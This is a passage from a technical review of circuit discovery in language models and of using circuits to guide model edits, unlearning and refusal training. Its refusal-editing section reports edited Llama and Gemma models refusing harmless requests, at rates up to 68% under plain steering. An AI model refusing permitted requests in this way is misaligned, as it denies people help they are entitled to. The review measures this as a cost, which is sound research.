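Whether having many explanations is a problem depends on what people want from them. Méloux and colleagues point out that philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one phenomenon, because these answer different questions or simplify in different ways. The rival explanations of the XOR network answer the same question at the same level of detail, so they conflict. One pragmatic response is to require only that an explanation help people predict or control the network's behaviour. Any of the 85 circuits can be used to predict the XOR network's outputs, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about all of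 them, since removing one may leave another working.

### Can interventions break the tie?

More demanding interventions can rule out some competing circuits. In another toy network, two subcircuits reproduced the full network's outputs equally well, even on noisy and unusual inputs. Changing single neurons within their normal range slightly favoured one subcircuit. Pushing those neurons to extreme values didn't help separate them, because the activation function flattens out there and most subcircuits passed. Extreme changes to neurons outside the subcircuits made both fail.

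The subcircuits differed more clearly when the experimenters treated each one as a unit and exchanged clean and corrupted activations either inside it or in everything around it. Several subcircuits had perfect scores when the exchange was inside, but one scored higher than the rest when it was outside. Several versions of that subcircuit, with the same neurons but different edges, still scored the same, so the experiment narrowed down which neurons mattered but not how they were connected.

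### Backup heads and parallel paths

Language models are highly redundant, which is the most likely reason for them to have rival circuits. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, where backup name mover heads take over when the regular ones are ablated. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023) for the Hydra effect, the more general finding that other heads contribute more when important ones are ablated.

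Redundant parts can also be active at the same time. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2 7B used several parallel pathways when it reasoned step by step. Each pathway wrote the answer to the output but drew on a different part of the text, such as the question or the reasoning so far.

A circuit without the backup heads can describe the intact model correctly, but not what happens after an ablation. If two active pathways can each produce the answer on their own, a circuit with either one is faithful, but it leaves out part of what the intact model does.

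### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use logic gates to work out which redundant edges a search will find. If the edges into a component form an AND gate, the component affects the output only when all of them are intact. In an OR gate, one intact edge is enough. In an ADDER gate, each edge makes its own contribution, and these add up.

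The table shows what an experimenter would see with two edges. The numbers are the receiving component's effect on the output, in arbitrary units.

| Gate | Both edges corrupted | One edge clean | Both edges clean | Corrupting one edge in a clean run | Restoring one edge in a corrupted run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | Lowers the effect by 1 | Changes nothing |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | Changes nothing | Raises the effect by 1 |
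| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 2 | Lowers the effect by 1 | Raises the effect by 1 |

Most discovery methods corrupt edges in a clean run, so they find all the edges of AND and ADDER gates. With an OR gate, ACDC removes whichever edge it visits first and keeps the other, while EAP scores both edges on the intact model, where neither seems to matter, and drops both. A method that restores edges in a corrupted run keeps both OR edges, but it misses edges of AND gates in the same way.

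Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods miss OR gates entirely, but the only such method they tested was plain EAP. EAP-IG does better in a simple model of an OR gate. Suppose each of two edges carries 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the component's effect is their sum, capped at 1. At the clean prompt the sum is 2, so the slope is zero and EAP gives both edges a score of zero. EAP-IG with five steps also measures the slope at blends where each edge carries 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The slope is 1 at 0.2 and 0.4, where the sum is below the cap, and zero at the other three points. The average slope is 0.4, so each edge scores −0.4 and both could stay in the circuit. This works because blending the prompts weakens both edges together, and it may work less neatly in a real model.

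Preferring small circuits makes the ambiguity worse. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but just one edge, which can be any of them, from each OR gate. If a behaviour involves ten OR gates with two edges each, 1,024 (2¹⁰) different circuits are equally small and equally faithful.

One solution is to run the search in both directions, corrupting edges in one and restoring them in the other, and compare the results. Edges found only by corrupting belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. This takes only a few times as much compute as a single search, whereas testing all combinations of edges is impossible in practice.

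Chen and colleagues checked the AND, OR and ADDER gate labels on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one edge from an OR gate had little effect, but this partly follows from the labeling method, which labels an edge OR when corrupting it seems not to matter.

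The method also assumes that the two searches should return about the same number of edges. If they do, each must find about as many edges that the other misses, so the method will label about as many edges AND as OR in any model, whatever the true proportions are. The labels may still help identify which edges are interchangeable. In the circuits Chen and colleagues examined, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the model needs together.

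### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained language models. They used the copying task on which they had compared ACDC with EAP-IG. In this task, the model sees a random sequence of words and has to continue it when it starts again. They changed only how common the words were, because the copying rule is the same for any words.

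Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text and used four frequency bands, each with 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. All the words in a prompt came from one band, except in a fifth, control condition, which drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three independently drawn sets of words for each of five models and five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

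In the table, overlap is the average Jaccard index between two circuits. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives the right word.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, same condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
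| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from the same band were slightly more alike than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. But circuits from the same band also differed a lot, especially in the larger models, so most of the variation came from drawing new words rather than from changing the band. The circuits also worked almost as well on the other conditions as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the circuits do the same job even though their edges might suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

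Interchangeable pairs of edges can't be the whole explanation. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band share about 56% of their edges. If ACDC picked one edge at random from each interchangeable pair, two runs would agree on half of the pairs, so such edges would have to make up about 89% of the circuit to produce this overlap. But on average, 27% of a circuit's edges were in the circuits for all five conditions. There must be larger groups of interchangeable edges, noise in the search, or both.

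There is good evidence that noise causes some of the differences between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked the edges by EAP-IG score. Edges that ACDC had found for only one condition mostly ranked around or below the cut-off for a circuit of that size, while edges it had found for all conditions ranked well above it. The heads known to match repeated words and copy the word that came next were mostly in the part that all the circuits share. So the circuits share the main mechanism and differ in many edges of marginal importance. This ambiguity is milder than the one in the XOR network, where the explanations describe different algorithms.

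Corrupting a circuit's edges while keeping all others clean also reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits and to below 0.5% for the rest. If the models had a second, fully separate copying circuit, it should have preserved the behaviour. The redundancy seems to be in edges around an essential core.

### Are the circuits really interchangeable?

The averages hide a sizeable difference in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits from the two lower-frequency bands were 92.1% accurate on words from the two higher-frequency bands, but circuits from the higher bands were only 71.7% accurate on words from the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the edges that the others use. That is plausible, but a circuit extracted from common words would still work noticeably worse on rare ones.

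Bayat Makou and colleagues added one band's edges to the core that all the circuits share. The gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band, depending on the model. They describe the added edges as those found for only one band, but they also report that such edges contribute almost nothing to accuracy. In every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit. The test therefore probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including many that several bands share. If so, it mostly repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer.

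In the strongest test, which doesn't use the circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the model on a prompt from one band and replaced its residual stream at the last token with the one from a prompt in another band. If the bands represent the answer in the same way, the model should output the second prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands succeeded about as often as swaps within a band, with a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points.

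The figures are for the layer where the swap worked best, in the last quarter or so of the network. By then the model has probably found the word to copy. A late swap therefore mostly shows that the models represent the answer in the same format for rare and common words, and gives little evidence about whether they found it in the same way.

For comparison, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy or to give a memorized answer, two rules that use different mechanisms. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

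Bayat Makou and colleagues state several limits of their study:

- They studied one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation. On the second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits again differed in their edges but transferred well. Only Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage on the band used for the search, of 1.9 percentage points.
- They kept or removed each edge at all token positions together. If two bands use the same edge at different positions, the circuits look the same.
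- Three sets of words per band is a small number, and they recommend at least five for models of a billion parameters or more.
- Their evidence directly supports noise in the search and the existence of several equally good circuits. It doesn't settle whether the model itself has several independent pathways, which would require ablating several circuits in a targeted way.

Two circuits with the same edges can also compute somewhat different things. Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that the same head in the IOI circuit can carry different signals on different sentence templates while playing the same general role. To find out whether two circuits are equivalent, researchers need to test each one on the other's prompts rather than just compare edges.

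### Can training leave only one circuit?

If the ambiguity comes from redundancy in the model, training might remove it, for example by keeping most weights at zero, which leaves less room for duplicate mechanisms. But Wu and colleagues found that these weight-sparse models still use different circuits for different templates.

Senthil Kumar's circuit condensation method targets one behaviour by removing weak edges and retraining the model to work without them. In GPT-2 small, the condensed IOI circuit keeps all three regular name movers but drops three of the eight backup name movers. Senthil Kumar suggests that backup heads do little in an intact model, so they rank low when edges are chosen for removal.

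The condensed circuits seem to be necessary as well as sufficient. Removing only the IOI circuit from the condensed models reduced median accuracy on choosing between the two names from 99% to 52%, about the level of guessing. Removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%. Removing the circuits for copying repeated text and completing Python documentation reduced accuracy on those tasks from 100% to 0%.

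Nineteen of the circuits had 13 edges or fewer, which was small enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset of their edges. Eleven had no smaller subset that still worked. In seven of the other eight, he could remove only one to three edges. The eighth had 12 edges, but three would have been enough.

These tests rule out smaller circuits inside the one that training produced, but not a different circuit elsewhere in the model. Senthil Kumar tested one kind of alternative by replacing each head that feeds the output with another head from the same layer. Accuracy fell to chance or below in 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model, so the choice of heads wasn't arbitrary. He also repeated each run with three random seeds, but notes that this tests stability, not uniqueness.

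The condensed circuit belongs to a different model, which is the main difficulty for someone who wants to understand the original. The condensed circuits still chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, and EAP-IG circuits from the original model typically contained all of the condensed circuit's edges. But this doesn't show that the original model relied only on those edges. If it had two ways to produce an answer and training removed one, the remaining circuit correctly describes the new model but omits part of how the old one worked.

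This matters less to a developer who plans to deploy the condensed model. However, condensing raises perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a median of 9% on ordinary text that the training procedure hadn't used. The benefit is also limited to the behaviour the developer chose. When Senthil Kumar condensed one behaviour, the circuits found for the other three were typically no smaller than before.

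## What goes wrong when a circuit guides a model edit?

Anyone who uses a circuit to edit a model assumes that the weights behind a behaviour are also the right weights to change. This can be false even if the circuit is stable and faithful. A faithfulness test shows that the circuit can reproduce the behaviour in the unedited model. Whether an edit works also depends on what else those weights do, how the model's computation shifts during the edit, and which other answers depend on the one that changes.

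### From a circuit to changed weights

An editor first chooses which weights to change (the localization step) and then changes them. The first step already loses some of the circuit's detail, because an edge has no weights of its own. The editor has to change the components at either end of the edge, which also changes everything else those components do.

One way to change the weights is a closed-form update, which computes the new values directly. The best-known example is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats one weight matrix *W* in an MLP block as a lookup table. A key vector *k* stands for a subject, such as the football coach Fernando Santos, and *W* turns it into a value vector with information about him. To make the model say that Santos is a citizen of Argentina rather than Portugal, ROME finds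 a value *v* that produces the answer "Argentina" and sets

W′ = W + (v − Wk) · uᵀ / (u · k), where u = C⁻¹k

Here *C* summarizes how key vectors vary in ordinary text. The new matrix maps *k* to exactly *v*. For any other key *k′*, the edit changes the output by v − Wk multiplied by (u · k′) / (u · k). If this ratio is 0.02 for another coach, his value vector moves by 2% of the change made for Santos. Using *C* keeps the ratio small for most keys because it steers *u* away from directions common in ordinary text.

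MEMIT, a later method from Meng and colleagues, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, restricts ROME and MEMIT to MLP layers in a discovered circuit. Users have to estimate *C* for each model and layer. The original ROME and MEMIT work used about 100,000 Wikipedia samples to estimate it, but CircuitKIT's built-in text is only large enough for a quick test of the software.

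The other way is restricted fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of the new behaviour and freezes all weights outside the circuit. Many editors do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each matrix *W* fixed and trains a small correction to it, giving W′ = W + (α/r)BA, where *A* and *B* are thin matrices of rank *r* and α sets the correction's strength.

Restricting an edit to a few weights could help no matter which weights the editor picks, because the model has less freedom to change in unwanted ways. To show that the circuit helped, an edit guided by it therefore has to beat an edit to the same number of random weights, as well as an edit to the whole model.

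### Hase and colleagues: does locating a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layer ROME edits. They added noise to the subject's token vectors until the model lost the fact, restored the clean activations at one place, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Restoring MLP blocks in the middle layers had large effects, and editing one of those blocks worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

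Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), mainly on the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. For many individual facts, they compared the tracing effect at different layers with how well ROME edits worked there. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to change at layers where its tracing effect is large.

They found almost no relationship between tracing results and edit success. Edits succeeded at layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did, and adding the tracing result explained at most a few percent more of the variation. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Tracing was noticeably informative for only one goal, making the model give the original answer when the subject's token vectors were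 noisy. That task closely resembles tracing itself, and even there the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

The structure of a transformer makes this less surprising. Every layer writes to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can add a new answer whether or not that layer supplied the old one. Locating a fact shows where the old answer comes from, but an editor who only wants a different answer can work at any layer where an edit can override it.

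The result is limited evidence about circuits because causal tracing scores each layer, whereas a circuit can pick out single heads and edges. The experiment also tested whether the new answer appears, so localization could still help remove old knowledge thoroughly or limit side effects.

### Unlearning: a case where location mattered

Guo, Syed and colleagues found such a benefit in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). Unlearning means removing knowledge or a skill from a trained model. They tried to remove facts about which sport an athlete plays, and facts from a more general set, by training only the components chosen by different localization methods.

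The method for choosing which components to edit made a large difference. Training the MLP layers that look up facts about a subject, which the researchers identified by studying the steps of factual recall, worked best. Those edits held up better when the questions came in a different format and when someone tried to teach the model the facts again, and they had fewer side effects. Methods that pick components mainly by their effect on the output did worse.

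This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Editing almost any layer may be enough to make the model give a new answer. But when the old fact must not come back, it matters whether the edit damages the place where the model looks the fact up or only blocks the route to one kind of answer.

The result is less encouraging for automatic circuit discovery than it may seem, because ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG all select edges by their effect on the output, the approach that Guo and colleagues found weaker. Their success depended on knowing what the components do, which a list of edges doesn't show.

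### Spillover: circuits made of parts that every task needs

An edit to a circuit can damage other behaviours that use the same components. Li and Subramani measured how specific circuits are to their tasks by setting each circuit's activations to zero and testing the model on all six tasks. For a task *A*, the specificity gap is

gap(A) = (loss on A from zeroing A's circuit) − (average loss on A from zeroing the other tasks' circuits)

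If zeroing the addition circuit lowers the model's accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and zeroing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 30 points on average, the gap is 30 points. A gap near zero means that the addition circuit matters no more to addition than the other tasks' circuits do on average.

| Circuit made of | EAP-IG | RelP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole components | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
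| Neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are hardly specific to a task, which fits the large overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, which suggests a general function unrelated to any one task.

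Editing only the components unique to one task's circuit may not protect other tasks. Li and Subramani tested this for pairs of tasks, using only components that appeared in the circuits of all prompts. Zeroing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Zeroing the unique ones usually hurt the other tasks at least about as much as their own. The exception was addition, where zeroing the unique components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

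These experiments probably overstate how much an actual edit would affect other tasks. Zeroing several whole MLP blocks may break the model for any task, which would by itself push the gap towards zero. A ROME update to one of those blocks changes its response to one key and leaves most of its function intact. The low gap still shows that a component circuit does little to help an editor find weights that serve only the target task, so the update method has to keep the edit local.

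Neuron circuits look like better targets, but few neurons recur across a task's prompts, so changing those that do may leave most of the computation on any particular prompt untouched. Li and Subramani found that sparse autoencoder features had almost the same specificity as neurons in Gemma 2 2B (28.3% of normal accuracy, against 29.7% for neurons), so changing the unit of analysis did not remove the trade-off.

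### Can circuit overlap predict the damage?

If edits spill over through shared parts, the overlap between two circuits should predict which behaviours an edit puts at risk. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reforming the Mechanism*, using logical reasoning in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model. Their tasks were inference patterns such as "A implies B, B implies C, therefore A implies C", filled in with different subject matter.

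One study used edge attribution patching (EAP) to find a circuit for each of several patterns and measured the distance between circuits in three ways, one derived from the Jaccard index. It then fine-tuned the model on a few examples of one pattern and measured how much accuracy changed on each of the others. The closer two circuits were, the more an edit to one pattern changed accuracy on the other. The correlation held across all three distance measures, different random seeds and different amounts of editing.

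Lei and colleagues describe interference as proportional to circuit overlap and call this the Circuit-Interference Law. Their data show only that the two tend to rise together in one model on one family of tasks. Their measure of interference also ignores direction, so it counts an improvement on another pattern the same as a loss. Patterns with similar circuits probably have similar prompts too, and that alone would make training on one affect the other.

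The second experiment is better evidence because it changes the circuits. Before editing, the paper's method, REdit, trains the model so that EAP scores become more alike for examples of the same pattern and less alike for examples of different patterns. Extra terms in the training objective protect the model's existing answers. An ordinary LoRA edit follows.

On the easiest problems, the model correctly answered 74.1% of other examples of the edited pattern after REdit and 63.8% after LoRA alone. It also kept 94.3% of its correct answers on other patterns after REdit and 84.9% after LoRA alone. REdit's advantage was smaller on the hardest problems (55.0% against 50.1% on the edited pattern, and 94.4% against 92.3% on other patterns), where ROME preserved the other patterns just as well as REdit. The error ranges are up to about three points.

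It remains unclear whether the circuits caused the improvement. REdit gives the model extra training on logic problems, and the same amount of training that ignores circuits might also help it tell the patterns apart. Lei and colleagues removed REdit's protective terms one at a time and compared it with another method for making models more modular, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the EAP scores. They found, however, that the benefit carried over to patterns left out of the reshaping, so the improvement is not just memorization of the training patterns.

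### Circuits that move during the edit

A circuit describes the model before the edit, but fine-tuning takes many steps and the model changes at each one. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked circuits through fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The experiments use the AND, OR and ADDER gates from earlier work that Hang Chen also led. In each run, the model learned a target task, such as arithmetic or classifying film reviews, while also training on a second task that it was supposed to retain.

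They introduced three measures:

- **Circuit distance** adds up the absolute change in every edge's effect between the original model and the current one. It grows when the behaviour moves to other edges.
- **Circuit stability** is the average rank correlation between the edge scores from two random fifths of the data. Chen and colleagues take a high value to mean that the model has consolidated the mechanism.
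- **Circuit conflict** counts how many requirements of the two tasks' circuits can't hold together. It uses logic gates because sharing a head need not cause a conflict if one of the tasks can use a backup.

When training could change all the weights, the circuits changed on every target task, including one on which the model was already more than 85% accurate. Attention changed more than the MLP blocks. On induction (continuing a repeated pattern), circuit distance was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLP blocks. On FEVER, a set of factual claims, it was 1.15 and 0.46. More training data left the distance about the same, but training on more tasks at once increased it.

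Some of this movement may be noise. Circuit stability on induction was 0.66 for attention and 0.85 for MLP blocks, so attention scores differed more than MLP scores between two data samples from the same model. Low stability may also reflect noisy scores rather than a mechanism the model is still learning. Comparing two circuits found in the same unchanged model would show how much distance between circuits arises without any training.

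In an experiment more directly relevant to editing, Chen and colleagues trained either the whole model, the 800 components (single weight matrices) in the original circuit, or 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. On arithmetic, training only the circuit preserved accuracy better than training the whole model, but not substantially better than training the random components.

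They attribute this to timing. Fine-tuning would normally recruit components outside the original circuit, but the restriction freezes them. Two further results support this explanation. Larger circuits, which include more of the components that become important later, did beat random sets. Accuracy on both arithmetic and the retained task also improved substantially when they ran full fine-tuning first, found the circuit in the resulting model, and then trained only those components in the original model. This isn't practical, because it requires the full training run that localization is meant to replace.

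Chen and colleagues also wanted to explain why earlier researchers had reported large benefits from localization. They suspected that those researchers had mostly edited factual knowledge, which relies on MLP blocks, whose circuits move less. To check, they made the model unlearn either hazardous biology knowledge or induction. They measured forgetting as the share of wrong answers on the task to be unlearned, and retained accuracy on a set of science questions.

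| Task to unlearn | Weights trained | Forgetting | Retained accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology knowledge | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology knowledge | Random components | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology knowledge | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random components | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

As predicted, the circuit beat random components, but only by about two points on biology and less than one on induction. The benefit is small even for knowledge, where localization should work well. Chen and colleagues found little variation across five seeds, although they report representative runs rather than averages. This is therefore fairly good evidence that a small circuit is a poor guide to long fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about edits that need only a few steps, since the circuit has less time to move.

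### A new answer with the old consequences

An edit can change the answer to the question it targets without changing other answers that depend on it. Suppose an edit changes the model's answer for Santos's citizenship from Portugal to Argentina. If a user then asks for the head of state of Santos's country of citizenship, the model should name Argentina's president, but it often still names Portugal's.

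*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* tests whether edited models can reason with their new facts. It uses MQuAKE, a benchmark of 3,000 invented changes to facts, with questions that need two, three or four steps of reasoning. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the model answered 61.5% of direct questions about the new facts correctly, but only 12.5% of the multi-step questions.

The proposed explanation is that multi-step questions use parts of the model that direct questions don't. In GPT-2 Large, EAP-IG found additional components in the middle and late layers for two-step questions. Patching experiments suggested that some heads mainly help retrieve the intermediate answer (the country), and that others, mostly in later layers, mainly help produce the final one. ROME changes the stored fact but not these routes.

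*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* introduces MCircKE, which tries to change both. For each fact, it joins the separate statements into one multi-step prompt and makes a corrupted prompt with another subject, such as Lionel Messi instead of Santos. It runs EAP-IG, keeps a fixed number of top edges (4,000 in GPT-2 Large and 10,000 in GPT-2 XL), and trains LoRA corrections only for the weight matrices in that circuit. The training data contain only the changed fact.

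The table shows accuracy in GPT-2 XL. CaKE, the strongest competitor, fine-tunes the model on artificial multi-step examples built from the changed fact, without searching for a circuit.

| Method | Direct questions | Multi-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 46.8% | 8.5% |
| ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% |
| LoRA on the full model | 52.9% | 25.6% |
| CaKE | 76.7% | 40.5% |
| MCircKE | 73.9% | 49.0% |
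| MCircKE with CaKE's training data | 77.4% | 49.4% |

MCircKE was four times as accurate as ROME on multi-step questions and beat CaKE with much less training data. Most of its gain over CaKE came from two-step questions, where its accuracy was 64.8% against CaKE's 46.6%. On four-step questions, the figures were 45.5% and 42.3%. In GPT-J, its lead over CaKE on all multi-step questions shrank to three points (59.3% against 56.3%). General ability hardly changed, with shifts of 0.10 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 0.24 on a common-sense test. These tests would probably miss damage to neighbouring facts, such as others about Santos.

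Editing the circuit also worked better than editing random weights. On 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, accuracy on multi-step questions was 67.7% after editing the circuit, 39.3% after editing all weights, 26.0% after editing only the MLP blocks and 15.1% after editing an equal number of random edges. These cases seem to be two-step questions, because the first two figures almost match the two-step results for MCircKE and full LoRA in the main experiment.

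It is unclear why the random edges did so badly. GPT-2 Large has 720 attention heads, so 4,000 random edges should touch most of them. If the method trains every matrix with an edge in the set, random edges should have scored close to the 39.3% from training the whole model. A control that matched the number of trained weights would be easier to interpret than one that matched the number of edges. The published figures also don't include the spread between seeds, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs.

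A more practical limitation is that MCircKE finds each circuit from a prompt that already chains together the facts in the test question. An editor who changes Santos's citizenship can't list all the questions whose answers depend on it. Circuits for different facts in GPT-2 Large overlapped much more than random sets of the same size, so a circuit from one chain of facts may help with others. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* leaves reusing circuits to future work. It also tests only one edit at a time. With thousands of edits, changes to shared routing heads could interfere with each other.

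### Teaching a model to refuse one kind of request

Refusals are a harder test of locality than facts, since the edited model should refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) edited six Llama and Gemma models to refuse requests in five categories: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content.

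Their method runs EAP-IG on a harmful prompt followed by the start of a refusal, with the same prompt followed by the start of a compliant answer as the corrupted input. It keeps the top 15% or 20% of the MLP blocks' output channels, which amounts to less than 5% of the model's weights. Two copies of the model then train only those weights, one on refusing and one on complying. The edited model is

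θ′ = θ + α · (θ₊ − θ₋)

where θ stands for the original weights, θ₊ and θ₋ for the copies trained to refuse and to comply, and α for the strength of the edit. Subtracting the two copies should cancel changes common to both, such as adapting to the wording of the prompts.

Kasliwal and colleagues compared this with the same edit applied to all MLP output weights. For two models, they also edited an equal number of the channels that EAP-IG scored lowest. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

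| Model | Category | All MLP output weights | Lowest-scoring channels | Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Crime | 86.0 / 15.4 | 65.0 / 1.2 | 83.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hate | 79.6 / 0.8 | 74.6 / 1.0 | 83.6 / 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Health | 49.2 / 13.8 | 19.0 / 0.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Legal | 46.8 / 7.6 | 18.8 / 1.6 | 42.6 / 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sexual | 63.6 / 3.8 | 46.2 / 1.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 |
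| Gemma-3-4B | Crime | 83.0 / 3.0 | 79.8 / 2.8 | 90.8 / 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Hate | 85.0 / 1.0 | 87.0 / 0.6 | 91.0 / 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Health | 52.4 / 12.4 | 62.6 / 26.4 | 52.2 / 9.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Legal | 34.0 / 6.4 | 27.2 / 8.2 | 36.8 / 11.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Sexual | 75.0 / 3.4 | 70.6 / 3.2 | 74.2 / 3.2 |

All of these edits had a large effect. The unedited Llama model refused 42.2% of the harmful requests about crime and 8.4% of those about sexual content. Editing only the circuit had the clearest benefit over editing all MLP output weights for crime in Llama. The circuit-edited model refused 2.6% of harmless requests instead of 15.4%, and only slightly fewer harmful ones. Elsewhere the benefit was smaller or absent. For sexual content in Llama, the circuit-edited model refused almost twice as many harmless requests as the model with all MLP output weights edited, and about the same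 share of harmful ones.

On average, editing the circuit increased refusals of harmful requests by 20 percentage points more than editing the lowest-scoring channels in Llama, but by only about four points more in Gemma. The test also favours the circuit, because Kasliwal and colleagues chose the edit strength α to suit the circuit and used the same value for the other channels, which might have needed a stronger edit. Random channels would have been a better control, because the lowest-scoring ones are the least promising choice.

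Activation steering, an alternative to the circuit edit, adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. Plain steering made the models refuse far too many harmless requests (25% in Llama and 68% in Gemma). A version that steers only when it detects a harmful request did about as well as the circuit edit on crime in Llama, but failed badly in some other cases. The circuit edit has the practical advantage of producing an ordinary model that needs no extra steps at run time.

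The edits mostly separated harmful from harmless requests, but they didn't separate one kind of harm from another. Llama's circuits for the five categories had an average Jaccard index of 0.57, compared with about 0.11 for two random sets of this size. Editing for crime raised the refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a broad test of unsafe requests, from 75.0% to 95.2%, with increases in every category. This is what we would expect from Lei and colleagues' results on similar circuits. The broad increase is welcome if the aim is a generally more cautious model, but not if a developer wants stricter answers on crime and unchanged ones on health.

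The edits had other side effects. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within 1.5 points of the original, but the Llama model edited for sexual content followed instructions less well (65.4% on a standard test, down from 73.9%). When Kasliwal and colleagues merged the sexual and health edits in Gemma, refusals of harmless requests fell from about 6% to 1.6%, which they see as better selectivity. But refusals of harmful health requests also fell, from 53.0% to 39.6%, so the merged edit may simply be weaker.

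All the refusal results come from a single random seed. Kasliwal and colleagues argue that the ranking of methods is consistent enough across 30 combinations of model and category to rule out noise. Their argument is reasonable for the large gaps over plain steering, but differences of two or three points between the circuit and all MLP output weights could easily change with another seed.

### Would another circuit have led to the same edit?

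Repeating the training with a new seed captures only some of the uncertainty, because rerunning circuit discovery might select different weights and so change the edit's effect.

The choice of discovery method can greatly change which components get edited. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small and compared each method's top 15 components with the 15 main heads of the hand-drawn circuit. EAP-IG found 60% of those heads. CD-T, which splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and tracks both through the model, found none, and 12 of its top 15 components were MLP blocks. Yet CD-T's circuit did well on both faithfulness tests (0.89 with corrupted activations and 1.00 with zeros, compared with 1.00 and 0.70 for EAP-IG). An editor who relied on faithfulness would accept either circuit, but would edit mostly attention heads with EAP-IG's and mostly MLP blocks with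 CD-T's.

CircuitKIT includes a score for this kind of uncertainty. The user repeats the search with several seeds, applies the edit each time, and calculates

- R₁, the agreement between the component scores of different searches, equal to (ρ + 1)/2 for an average rank correlation ρ
- R₂, the average size of the edit's effect, on a scale from 0 to 1
- R₃, the consistency of that effect, equal to 1 minus its standard deviation divided by its mean (and never below 0)

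The reliability index is the harmonic mean of R₁, R₂ and R₃, so a single low value pulls it down sharply. Suppose edits based on three searches improve accuracy by 2, 6 and 10 points. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 4, so R₃ is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. If R₁ is 0.9 and R₂ is 0.5, the index is 0.49, even though the searches ranked the components almost identically.

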